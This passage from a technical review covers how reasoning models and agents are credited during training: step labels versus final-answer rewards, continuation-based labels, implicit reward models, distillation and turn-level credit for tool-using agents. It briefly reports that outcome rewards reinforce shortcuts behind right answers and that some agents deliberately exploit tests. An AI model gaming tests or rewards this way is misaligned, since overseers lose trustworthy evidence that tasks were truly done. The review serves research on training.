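- one learned only whether the large model had found any wrong step;
- one learned only whether the final answer was right.

The small model trained on the location of the first error did best at every training set size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. This fits the ten-step example, where marking the first error gave more than six times as much information as a final verdict.

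The model trained on final answers did worst. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to *false positives*, solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning and so are labelled correct. They think the MATH dataset may exaggerate this problem, and they regard the model trained on the large model's overall verdicts as the fairer version of outcome supervision. Compared with that model, the benefit of step labels is smaller but still substantial. The large model's mistakes affected both sets of labels, so the experiment does not show how much a human labeller's mistakes would change the result.

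The choice of which solutions to label also mattered. Lightman and colleagues used a small reward model to score 1,000 solutions per problem, then built the training set mainly from solutions that it rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. Each of these contained a mistake that the small model had missed. The researchers estimate that random selection would need 2.6 times as many labels to do as well. When they retrained the small model as new labels came in, training became unstable and brought no further gain.

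### What the two comparisons established

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers between process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues found a large difference, which they attribute to scale, since PRM800K has 48 times as many labelled solutions as the earlier study. They also write that process supervision needed less data in that study, whereas Uesato and colleagues describe outcome supervision as needing fewer labels.

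Both descriptions can be right because they count different things. The process reward model in the earlier study learned from 1,560 solutions, while the outcome reward model learned from 96 solutions for each of about 7,100 problems, or about 680,000 in total. But a program could label all 680,000 by comparing final answers, and the process model started as a copy of an outcome model. For training the model that solves the problems, worked traces needed far more human labelling than final answers did.

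The comparisons also tested different uses of step labels. Lightman and colleagues showed that the labels make a reward model better at choosing among existing solutions, but they did not test whether a model trained with the labels would solve more problems. The nearest evidence, from Uesato and colleagues, shows no benefit, with 12.9% error using process scores and 12.7% using outcome scores. R1-Zero's results later showed that high scores in competition mathematics don't require human step labels. There is better evidence that the labels improve the steps themselves, which both Lightman's and Uesato's groups also want for safety reasons.

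### How often current models are right for wrong reasons

Recent studies give very different rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers, mostly because they count different flaws. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counts missing steps and misunderstood theorems but lets its human readers ignore small slips that don't affect the answer, whereas Uesato and colleagues count any wrong step.

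The rate of right answers from wrong steps can change by a factor of ten depending on how a wrong step is defined. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a right answer and at least one reasoning error. In eight of them, the error was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the conclusion. Only two had a serious failure in the argument for the answer. In one of these, about how a mute changes the vibration of a violin, the conclusion was true for a reason the model had not given.

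Models that write long chains of reasoning make many errors that don't affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps the final answer depended on and found that about 89% of the wrong steps were never used to reach it. The two language models that labelled the steps agreed closely on that figure, but disagreed about how many wrong steps contributed to a wrong answer. The share was 7.0% by one model's labels and 1.1% by the other's. Individual errors therefore seem to do little harm, at least in the models studied, and a trainer who penalises every wrong step would mostly be penalising exploration.

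Shortcuts are more common than outright errors of logic. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with PhDs checked samples of solutions to difficult science questions for shortcuts, and used the results to correct an automated auditor's counts. For the three strongest models, the corrected shortcut rates were about 37% in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry. Only one expert judged each solution, so these rates probably depend a lot on what each expert accepted as a proper method.

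Some high rates of faulty reasoning behind right answers come from deliberately hard cases. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) selected 32 questions on which a weaker model had reached the right answer only by faulty reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 had faulty reasoning. Strong models can therefore still make this mistake, but these results don't measure how often it happens on ordinary questions. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) had people grade solutions to olympiad problems and concluded that final answers greatly overstate how well models reason. Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old.

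For training, it matters whether an error contributed to the right answer or only accompanied it. A final-answer reward need not discourage a slip that the model later corrects. But when a shortcut produces the right answer, the reward makes the model more likely to use that shortcut again. If more than a third of the right answers to some kinds of question come from shortcuts, more than a third of the rewards for those questions reinforce shortcuts.

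### How well people and models find the wrong step

Researchers usually test step checkers on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, a checker gets one accuracy score for solutions with an error, where it has to find the exact step, and another for solutions without one. If these are $a$ and $b$, the overall score is

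$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A checker that approves everything has $a=0$ and $b=1$, so it scores zero instead of the 50% an ordinary average would give. A checker with 60% accuracy on faulty solutions and 90% on correct ones scores 72%. Another common test, PRMBench, draws its solutions from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves out checkers trained on PRM800K when it reports PRMBench results.

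The formula penalises excessive approval, which is a real weakness in checkers. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had people label the steps of agents that use tools, and found that language models acting as checkers lean strongly towards calling steps correct. They also mistake harmless exploration for error, such as opening a page that turns out to be irrelevant. Models that were good at judging whole attempts tended to be good at judging steps too. But the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and recommends measuring both, since a checker can recognise a wrong answer without finding where the reasoning failed.

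In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, an automated auditor flagged about 21% of chemistry solutions for shortcuts, but experts' findings raised the estimated share to 38%. Even if every flag was justified, the auditor must have missed at least 45% of the shortcuts in chemistry. By the same reasoning, it missed at least 41% in physics and 16% in mathematics.

Human step labels are also imperfect. In a study by Uesato and colleagues, readers looked for the first wrong step in the training solutions, and their agreement was 0.915 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.34 when they judged whether a solution with a right answer contained any error. Readers know that a solution with a wrong answer contains a mistake, but they accept doubtful steps more easily when the answer is right. Human labels are therefore least reliable for solutions whose errors a check of the final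 answer can't catch.

Good labels also require choosing people and data carefully. Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 of 91 candidate labelers and later discarded the work of four of them, about a fifth of the training labels. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, joined by a fourth in some unclear cases, and the project still discarded about 15% of the data.

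Labeling takes much longer in subjects that require expertise. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had clinicians answer difficult medical questions and evaluate a language model's explanations. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. In a separate set of explanations about surgery, two reviewers checked every sentence. At least one reviewer objected to 1,077 sentences, but the other saw no problem with 479 of them.

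One clinician spending 29 minutes on each solution would need about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work, to label as many solutions as PRM800K contains, not counting time to check the labels. The 21 seconds that Yih and colleagues measured came from simple questions and a specially built interface. As models take on harder problems, the solutions take longer to read and fewer people can judge them, so researchers have a strong reason to look for ways to label steps without people.

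## Step signals made without human labels

A program that can only compare final answers can still label steps. A model finishes a solution several times from the same first few steps, and the program counts how many attempts reach the right answer. If the count falls to zero after a step, that step is probably wrong. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to label about 270,000 solutions to competition problems, compared with the 75,000 that people labelled for PRM800K.

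Researchers have since found several other ways to get step signals without human labels. These methods differ in how much computation they need and whether they use anything beyond the answer key.

### Finishing each partial solution many times

Suppose a model finishes a partial solution $N$ times and gets the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and the right answer is $a^*$. Wang, Li and colleagues define two labels for the last step of the partial solution:

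$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a^*],\qquad y^{\text{hard}}=\max_j \mathbf 1[a_j=a^*].$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. With unlimited continuations, the soft label would equal the action value of the step for the model that writes the continuations. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained their scorer on the hard labels, which suited their software better.

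For the ten-step system described earlier, eight continuations would give these results:

| Starting point | Chance that one continuation succeeds | Average successes in eight | Chance of a hard label of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a correct step 1 | 0.134 | 1.1 | 68% |
| After five correct steps | 0.328 | 2.6 | 96% |
| After nine correct steps | 0.8 | 6.4 | more than 99.9% |
| After any wrong step | 0 | 0 | 0% |

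A wrong step always gets a 0 here, because the system never fixes an error. But a correct first step also gets a 0 about 32% of the time, because the system usually makes an error later. The label therefore depends on both the step and the ability of the model that finishes the solution.

A model that repairs errors or guesses well causes the opposite mistake, in which a wrong step is labeled good. If the model reaches the right answer from a wrong step 5% of the time, that step gets a hard label of "good" 34% of the time with eight continuations and 96% with 64. When Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, probably for this reason. The soft labels kept improving, although scorers trained on either kind performed about the same.

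The continuations take far more computation than the original attempt. Each continuation after step 1 has nine more steps to write, each one after step 2 has eight, and so on. For one ten-step attempt, this comes to

$$8\times(9+8+\dots+1)=360\ \text{steps},$$

or as much text as 36 more attempts. In general, $N$ continuations from every step of an $H$-step attempt add the equivalent of $N(H-1)/2$ attempts. With 100 steps and eight continuations, that is 396.

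Continuations help most when the step is near the end of an attempt, because they hold all the earlier steps fixed. By the looser of the two tests used earlier, a trainer needs about 32 whole attempts to show that one step of the ten-step system matters. Starting from a correct first step, it takes about 26 continuations, which is hardly an improvement. But when a correct ninth step follows eight correct ones, 80% of the continuations succeed, so one or two are enough. In a thirty-step version, the trainer would need about 3,200 whole attempts for any step, compared with about 2,600 continuations for the first step and one or two for the second to last.

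Continuations show where this particular model's chance of success rises and falls, which the answer key does not contain. They add no information about the problem itself, because anyone with the answer key could tell whether each one reached the right answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues had their scorer choose among 256 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote for each MATH500 problem. The scorer's choice was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for the most common answer. They also used the scorer to train a smaller model, Mistral-7B. Training with step scores raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while training with outcome scores raised it to 31.3%. The step scorer also did better than the outcome scorer when both learned from the same number of solutions, but its labels took far more computation to produce.

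A learned scorer can also become outdated. After Mistral-7B had trained on the step scores, the solution the scorer picked from the model's attempts was right 41.1% of the time, slightly less often than the model's most common answer (42.3%). Wang, Li and colleagues think the scorer was no longer good enough to judge the improved model. The labels were also much worse when the model that finished the solutions had not trained on the same questions, so the labels may be less reliable for new problems.

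Continuation labels are weakest on hard problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. On school problems, the version trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 62.5% and the version trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 68.2%. On the hardest set of olympiad problems, their scores were 7.7% and 44.3%. When a problem is hard enough, the model fails even when it continues from a correct step, so the label no longer separates correct steps from wrong ones.

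Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, avoid outdated scorers by making new continuations throughout training. Their method replaces PPO's critic with

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A(s_t,a_t)=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),$$

where $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ are continuations from the partial solution $s_t$, and $K$ is normally nine. They calculate one advantage for each reasoning step and apply it to every token in that step, which saves a great deal of computation compared with estimating one for each token.

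These estimates are correct on average even with a single continuation, but each one is noisy. A correct first step in the ten-step example has an advantage of 0.027. With nine continuations before the step and nine after it, the standard error is 0.15, almost six times as large. Reducing the standard error to the size of the advantage would take about 300 continuations on each side. Training still works because the errors tend to cancel over many attempts.

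Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the estimates against success rates measured from 256 continuations per step. For their 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, between 70% and 90% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the measured rate, compared with at most 65% of the critic's. When they sampled five next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of training.

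Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, and PPO needed 2.8 times as many updates to get there. A 1.1-billion-parameter model needed one-ninth of the updates and one-third of the time. The method also reached higher accuracy than GRPO. However, every method had the same number of training attempts, not counting the continuations, so GRPO might have done better if it had generated as much text. The method would also need more computation for long chains of reasoning, because the computation relative to an ordinary attempt grows with the number of steps.

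Restarting from saved text isn't quite the same as resuming the original computation, even with a fixed model. Zhang recommends repeating identical continuations to see how much the results vary by chance. He also regards a learned scorer's outputs as stand-ins for credit until someone checks them against real continuations.

### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

A trainer can turn estimated success rates into rewards in two obvious ways. Math-Shepherd's scorer rewards each step with the chance of success after it, which is called the action value. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends rewarding the change in that chance from before the step to after it, which is called the advantage.

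Action values and advantages differ most clearly for a step that achieves nothing. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem and adds a remark that doesn't change that chance. The remark has an action value of 0.9 and an advantage of zero. Ten such remarks would earn a total reward of 9 if each step were rewarded by its action value, but nothing if rewarded by its advantage.

Jia and colleagues proved that a system trained to maximise action values can end up with the wrong policy. In a simplified telling of their example, a solver first chooses method B or method C, and then finishes the work carefully or carelessly. The success rates come from a reference policy that always chooses B and is always careless:

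| Choices | Actual reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

The best choice is to use method B carefully. But C looks better at the first step, because the careless reference policy would earn 1/2 with C and nothing with B. Adding up action values counts that 1/2 as well as the final reward, so using C carefully gets the highest total. The advantages, by contrast, add up to exactly the actual rewards.

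This is true for any reference policy $\mu$, because

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The left side is how much more the new policy $\pi$ earns than $\mu$. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest actual reward. Jia and colleagues show that if the estimated advantages have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, and training finds the best policy for those estimates, that policy falls short of the true best by at most $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. Here $C$ measures state-action coverage, and it again becomes enormous when the state is the whole text so far.

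The theorem proves that action values can mislead, but they don't always. Mistral-7B improved more with Math-Shepherd's scorer, which rewards something close to action values, than with outcome scores.

Advantages distinguish the steps of an attempt only if the training method credits each step mainly with its own advantage. If the method instead credits each step with all the rewards after it, each step gets only the final reward minus a baseline, as with PPO's critic at $\lambda=1$.

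It also matters which policy finishes the solutions. If it is the model in training, the changes in its chance of success after each step are the advantages that a policy gradient already estimates, so measuring them better doesn't change the direction of the average update. These changes are also close to zero on problems that the model almost never solves. A solver that could repair any error would be no more useful, because no step would change its chance of success.

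*Rewarding Progress* therefore measures the change under a separate "prover" policy. A good prover has to succeed sometimes, but not so easily that bad steps make no difference. Jia and colleagues' result implies that using a different prover does not change which policy is best. Searches guided by verifiers trained to predict this kind of progress were over 8% more accurate than searches guided by outcome reward models, and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient with computation. However, training the verifiers required estimates of the prover's success.

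### Scorers that learn steps from final answers

A large set of solutions marked only right or wrong contains some information about individual steps. If "$7\times8=54$" appears often in wrong solutions and almost never in right ones, a scorer can learn that this step is an error without generating any continuations. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists many methods of this kind, including one that gives steps provisional labels based on the final answer.

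*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gets step scores by expressing the outcome reward in a particular form. It compares two language models, one in training, $\pi_\theta$, and one fixed, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score for a whole solution $y$ is

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

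where $\beta$ sets the scale. Training raises the total for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, every token automatically gets a score of its own. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the fixed model gives it 0.04, the token's score is $-0.69\beta$. Scoring a solution this way only requires both models to read it once.

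On MATH, this method was better than the alternatives at choosing solutions and took fewer resources to develop. Training it further on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. Those labels also came from final answers, so they may have added little useful information beyond what the final answers had already provided, or they may have been too noisy to help.

However, training constrains only the sum of the scores, so the formula does not ensure that they are in the right places. A scorer could lower the total for a wrong solution by giving a low score to a clumsy phrase near the end instead of the actual error.

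Another approach assumes that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest step. A right solution should then contain only good steps, and a wrong one should contain at least one bad step. The scorer gives each step a score $s_t$ and combines them into a soft version of the minimum, for example

$$S=\sum_t w_t s_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{-s_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-s_k/\tau}}.$$

If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the third gets 99.7% of the weight and the total is 0.20. When the solution is wrong, training mostly lowers the score of the step that already looks worst. Treating a solution as only as good as its worst step is sensible for a proof, but not for a model that makes an error and later corrects it. Training this way can also reinforce a bad first guess about which step was wrong.

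Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use a product instead. Their scorer estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first to go wrong, given that the earlier steps were all right. The probability that the whole solution is right, and the reward for each step, are then

$$S=\prod_t(1-h_t),\qquad r_t=\log(1-h_t).$$

For the ten-step system, every $h_t$ is 0.2, every step scores −0.22, and the scores add up to the logarithm of the pass rate. In a search that kept the most promising of 100 partial solutions, a small model using this scorer reached the right answer on 63.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 58.8% for the next best scorer. But the scorer trained on the position of the first error in Math-Shepherd's data as well as on final answers, so it depended on all the continuations used to make those labels.

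Fan and colleagues train a language model to check a solution's steps in ordinary language, label each one, and then judge whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that judgment is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the model wrote about the steps. GRPO then applies this reward to everything the model wrote, including the step labels.

In one example, a solution includes the claim that 0 raised to an enormous power is 1, justified by the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. The checking model detects the swapped base and exponent, marks the step as wrong, and correctly rejects the answer. Finding the error helps the model reach the right verdict, so rewarding correct verdicts also tends to reward finding errors.

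These are ProcessBench scores for the same base model, which has 4 billion parameters:

| Method | Solutions used for training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written checks, no training | 0 | 63.8% |
| Scores from the ratio of two models | 3,200 | 26.7% |
| Scores from the ratio of two models | 197,000 | 41.5% |
| Written checks, rewarded for the verdict | 3,200 | 77.7% |

The ratio method did worse than the base model did without any training. A scorer trained on continuation labels reached 61.7%. When Fan and colleagues started from a version of the model that writes longer reasoning, the score rose from 60.3% to 85.2%, above GPT-5.4 (79.4%) and below OpenAI's older o1-mini (87.9%).

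They support the method with a bound on information. Let $D$ be whether the solution is right, $Y$ the correct step labels, $Z$ the written check, and $X$ what the model has worked out before writing. If the model's verdict is wrong with probability $e$, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid X)\;\ge\; H(D\mid X)-h(e)-H(D\mid Y,X),$$

where $I$ is the information that the check carries about the step labels and $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. Suppose the verdict starts as a coin toss, the model ends up wrong 10% of the time, and the steps fully determine the result. The bound then guarantees 0.53 bits. That is very little compared with the 7.2 bits needed to mark all ten steps in the earlier example. A check consisting only of the word "wrong" could satisfy it too, since knowing that the answer is wrong reveals something about the steps. The evidence that the model finds the right step comes from the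 experiments.

The experiments also show that this can fail. When the model gave labels without writing any reasoning, training raised its score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it wrote reasoning. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at predicting whether solutions were right, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked and then declined. It had apparently learned to recognise bad solutions without locating the error.

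The 3,200 training verdicts carry at most 3,200 bits, so the model must already have known most of what it needed to check mathematics. Better error detection helped only slightly in choosing answers. Given eight solutions to each problem, the version that writes longer reasoning chose a correct one 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% afterwards. Written checks are also long, averaging about 1,800 tokens in one test, several times the length of a solution to an easy school problem.

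### Repairing the first error

The experiments by Yang and colleagues with corrected steps were the first part of a training method that replaces a bad step with a better one, which a score alone cannot do. The model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds its first wrong step and writes a replacement, usually in fewer than 200 tokens. It then learns to imitate the correct steps before the error, followed by the replacement. Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers comes afterwards.

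More than 60% of the first errors came after the fiftieth step, so a hint about how to begin would often not address them. The model attempted 32 continuations for each of 334 very hard problems. It solved 80 of the problems at least once when it continued from its own replacement step, and 29 when it continued from the original error. With replacement steps written by a 30-billion-parameter model, it solved 101.

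The model does not learn to imitate the rest of the corrected solution. Including that part in training nearly halved the number of problems solved, probably because the model then explored fewer ways to continue. Yang and colleagues also kept only the replacements that led to at least one right answer in 32 continuations, which left 1,076 of about 4,500.

They compared several ways of using the reference solutions before or during reinforcement learning. These are averages over four difficult mathematics tests:

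| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.0% |
| Imitating reference solutions first | 21.2% |
| Imitating the model's own rewritten solutions first | 28.7% |
| Giving part of a reference solution as a hint | 29.9% |
| Imitating corrected steps first | 34.9% |

Two of the four scores measure success on a single attempt, and the other two measure at least one success in eight attempts. Imitating the reference solutions made the model worse than it was before any training. The solutions were worded very differently from the model's own writing, and learning that wording made its later choices more random. A corrected attempt is almost entirely text that the model wrote itself.

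The method improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by three percentage points, and part of that gain was measured on small tests. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 25.6% against 23.5%, but the test used only 40 problems.

Yang and colleagues describe their method as requiring far fewer resources than a process reward model, and mention one family of such models that took about three million attempts to build. But their own training problems came from a pool of more than 100,000, from which they kept only those that earlier models had failed 64 or 128 times in a row. Giving every problem in the pool its full number of attempts would take about 7 million attempts. Testing the replacements took about 144,000 more. The other methods in the comparison also needed hard problems, so this filtering is not specific to Yang and colleagues' method, but it shows that finding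 suitable problems can take more attempts than assigning credit.

This method adds much more information than continuations do, because a reference solution contains the steps as well as the answer. People had written most of the solutions for other purposes, and Google's Gemini wrote the rest. The method requires these worked solutions but no human step labels.

### A target for every token

If a better model is available, it can judge every token directly. In *on-policy distillation*, the student makes its own attempt and the teacher reads it. At each point, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write the same token. The student's score for the token is

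$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the student writes "54" after "$7\times8=$" with probability 0.3, and the teacher would write it with probability 0.001. The score for "54" is −5.7. If both would write "therefore" with the same probability, its score is zero. The student's average score is at most zero, which it reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's.

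The teacher's scores can isolate a single error. If the student goes wrong at the seventh of ten steps and then reasons correctly from its mistake, the teacher may give only the seventh step a very low score. Imitating worked traces doesn't correct the student in this way, because the traces never contain its own mistakes. But the score measures disagreement rather than error, so a valid method that the teacher rarely uses also gets a low score. A student that learns only from these scores also gets no signal for becoming better than its teacher.

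The teacher's reading takes fairly little compute. By a common rule of thumb, a model does about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about 6 to learn from one. A student that writes an attempt and learns from it therefore does about 8 operations per parameter for each token. Per student parameter, a teacher of the same size adds 2 operations for each token it reads, and a teacher ten times as large adds 20. Writing eight continuations from every step of a ten-step attempt would add 72.

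Those figures exclude the computation used to train the teacher. In the experiment by Zhu, Alur and Kang described earlier, the teacher was a more fully trained copy of the student and had itself learned from verdicts. The method saves computation overall only if the teacher already exists or can train several students. The teacher also passes on information from its own training data, so the result depends on more than the student's small number of problems and labels.

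A stronger model can also act as a teacher and label whole steps. Fan and colleagues report a ProcessBench score of 74.3% for a 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on stronger models' judgments, compared with 28.9% for one of the same size trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The two also differed in their starting models and training problems, but the gap is large enough to suggest that knowledge from stronger models accounts for much of it.

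In *self-distillation*, the model is its own teacher, with some extra text to read. It makes an attempt and receives feedback $c$, such as an error message, a comment or a reference solution. It then reads the attempt again with the feedback in front of it. The score for each token is

$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid c,\,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

If the feedback "the units in line three are wrong" lowers the probability of a token in that line from 0.5 to 0.05, the token scores −2.3. The extra computation is one more forward pass through a model of the same size.

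Bayes' rule gives another way to understand this score. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another,

$$\frac{\pi(y_t\mid c,\,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}=\frac{\Pr(c\mid y_{\le t})}{\Pr(c\mid y_{<t})}.$$

The right side shows how much the token changed the probability of receiving that feedback. When the feedback is "this answer is right", the score is the change in the logarithm of the model's estimate of its chance of success. In that case, self-distillation estimates much the same thing as continuations do, but it needs one extra reading instead of dozens of new attempts. The estimate is only as good as the model's judgment of its own work, and the model's probabilities are not guaranteed to be consistent.

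The feedback therefore determines whether self-distillation adds any information. A compiler's error message or a reference solution can give the model information it lacked, while a bare verdict adds at most one bit and the model must work out the rest. Yang and colleagues' corrections give some idea of the difference, although they used imitation instead of token scores. On the hardest problems, corrections the model wrote while seeing a reference solution led to success about nine times as often as those it wrote without one.

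## Long tasks with tools and many turns

Continuations and self-distillation are easiest to use when an attempt is only text, because a trainer can return to any point by copying the text up to it. An agent that browses websites, runs code or edits files also changes things outside the text. Zhang estimates that attempts take 5 to 20 turns for simulated housework or shopping, and 20 to more than 100 for software repair. In one software set-up, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

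In each turn, the agent writes a message that usually contains a command, and the environment replies. The replies are hard to predict, since a web service may time out or a page may have changed since the last visit. Part of the environment's state is hidden. The agent knows what a file contains only after opening it, and it sees only the parts of a database that its queries return. The agent can therefore get a bad result without having made a bad decision. It may have lacked information that no available action could have provided, or made a sensible search that found nothing. Zhang notes that most methods of assigning credit don't distinguish these cases from bad decisions.

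### A software repair, turn by turn

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes a typical set-up for software repair. The agent works on a copy of a program's code inside a container, an isolated environment on a computer. It can search the code, edit files and run commands for up to 100 turns, and the environment then evaluates its changes. Here is a short invented attempt, in which a hotel's booking program charges for too few nights if the clocks go forward during a stay:

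| Turn | Action | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the code that counts nights | It is in the billing file |
| 2 | Open the file | The code divides the hours from the first midnight to the last by 24 and rounds down |
| 3 | Run the existing tests | All 212 pass |
| 4 | Write a script that recreates the complaint | Three nights in March count as two |
| 5 | Change the code to round up | File saved |
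| 6 | Run the script again | Three nights in March count as three |
| 7 | Run the existing tests again | All 212 pass |
| 8 | Submit the change | None |

The trainer now runs tests that the agent has never seen. The March stay lasts 71 hours, which rounds up correctly to three nights. But another test covers October, when the clocks go back and three nights last 73 hours. The new code charges for four nights, so the attempt fails and earns zero.

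The mistake was in turn 5, where the agent should have subtracted one calendar date from the other. Turns 1 to 4 were good, but if another attempt in the group passed, GRPO makes all eight turns less likely. Over many attempts, training will still favour subtracting dates if attempts that do so pass more often than those that round up.

A report that named the October test would point towards the faulty edit, but a pass-or-fail reward discards it. A pass can also mislead. Without the October test, the same change would have earned full reward, and training would have reinforced rounding up. (Some agents exploit tests deliberately, which is why *One to More, More to One* (2026) audits its tasks and adds controls against hacking.)

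Even a trainer who knew that turn 5 was to blame would still have to work out which of its tokens mattered. The message in that turn might contain 300 tokens, only a few of which express the decision to round up. Zhang therefore divides credit assignment for agents into two levels, which turn mattered and which tokens within it mattered. Many turn-level methods address only the first level and give every token in a turn the same credit.

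An early mistake makes the first level harder. If the agent had opened the wrong file in turn 2, it might have done sixty turns of competent work on the wrong code.

### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Running the agent to the end of the task several times from every turn would show where its chance of success changed, but each continuation would need its own copy of the environment and perhaps dozens more turns. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that compares actions without these extra continuations. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and GiGPO compares the actions it took in situations that happen to occur more than once, whether in different attempts or in the same one.

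If the only reward $R$ comes at the last turn $T$, the score for the action in turn $t$ is

$$R_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}R,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that favours faster success. The action's step-level advantage is this score minus the average for all actions taken in the same situation. (One version also divides by the standard deviation.) GiGPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

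In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent is shopping online and reaches a page of search results. In one attempt it clicks the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another attempt it clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the product. With $\gamma=0.95$, the scores and advantages are:

| Action on the results page | Score | Step-level advantage |
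|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Second item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered. It scores lower than the right one only because of the discount, and with $\gamma=1$ both clicks would score 1.

The comparisons add little computing time. In ALFWorld, a household simulation, finding the repeated situations and comparing the actions took about half a second of each 363-second round of training. More than 65% of situations occurred more than once, partly because untrained agents repeat the same loops. Late in training, most groups contained six to eight actions, close to the number of attempts per task, because the attempts had become similar, so there was probably less to learn from comparing them.

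If no state occurs twice, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. This is probably a problem in software repair, because two attempts no longer share a state once they edit a file differently.

### Separate credit for plans and actions

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a long task into stretches, each with its own subgoal. To clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, for example, the model has to find the cup, clean it and put it away. In every turn, the model decides whether to keep its current subgoal or switch, then writes the subgoal and an action. Nobody supplies or labels the subgoals, and the reward still comes from the result of the task.

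A critic with two outputs predicts the chance of success. One output, $V^{\text{new}}(s)$, applies if the agent chooses a new subgoal in situation $s$, and the other, $V^{\text{keep}}(s,o)$, applies if it continues with subgoal $o$. With no discounting, and with each decision judged only by the next prediction, the credits are

$$A^{\text{subgoal}}=V^{\text{new}}(s')-V^{\text{new}}(s),\qquad A^{\text{switch}}=(q-\beta)\big[V^{\text{new}}(s)-V^{\text{keep}}(s,o)\big].$$

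In the first formula, $s$ is the situation in which the agent chose the subgoal, and $s'$ is the situation in which it next chose another subgoal. In the second, $q$ is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it didn't, and $\beta$ is the probability that it would switch.

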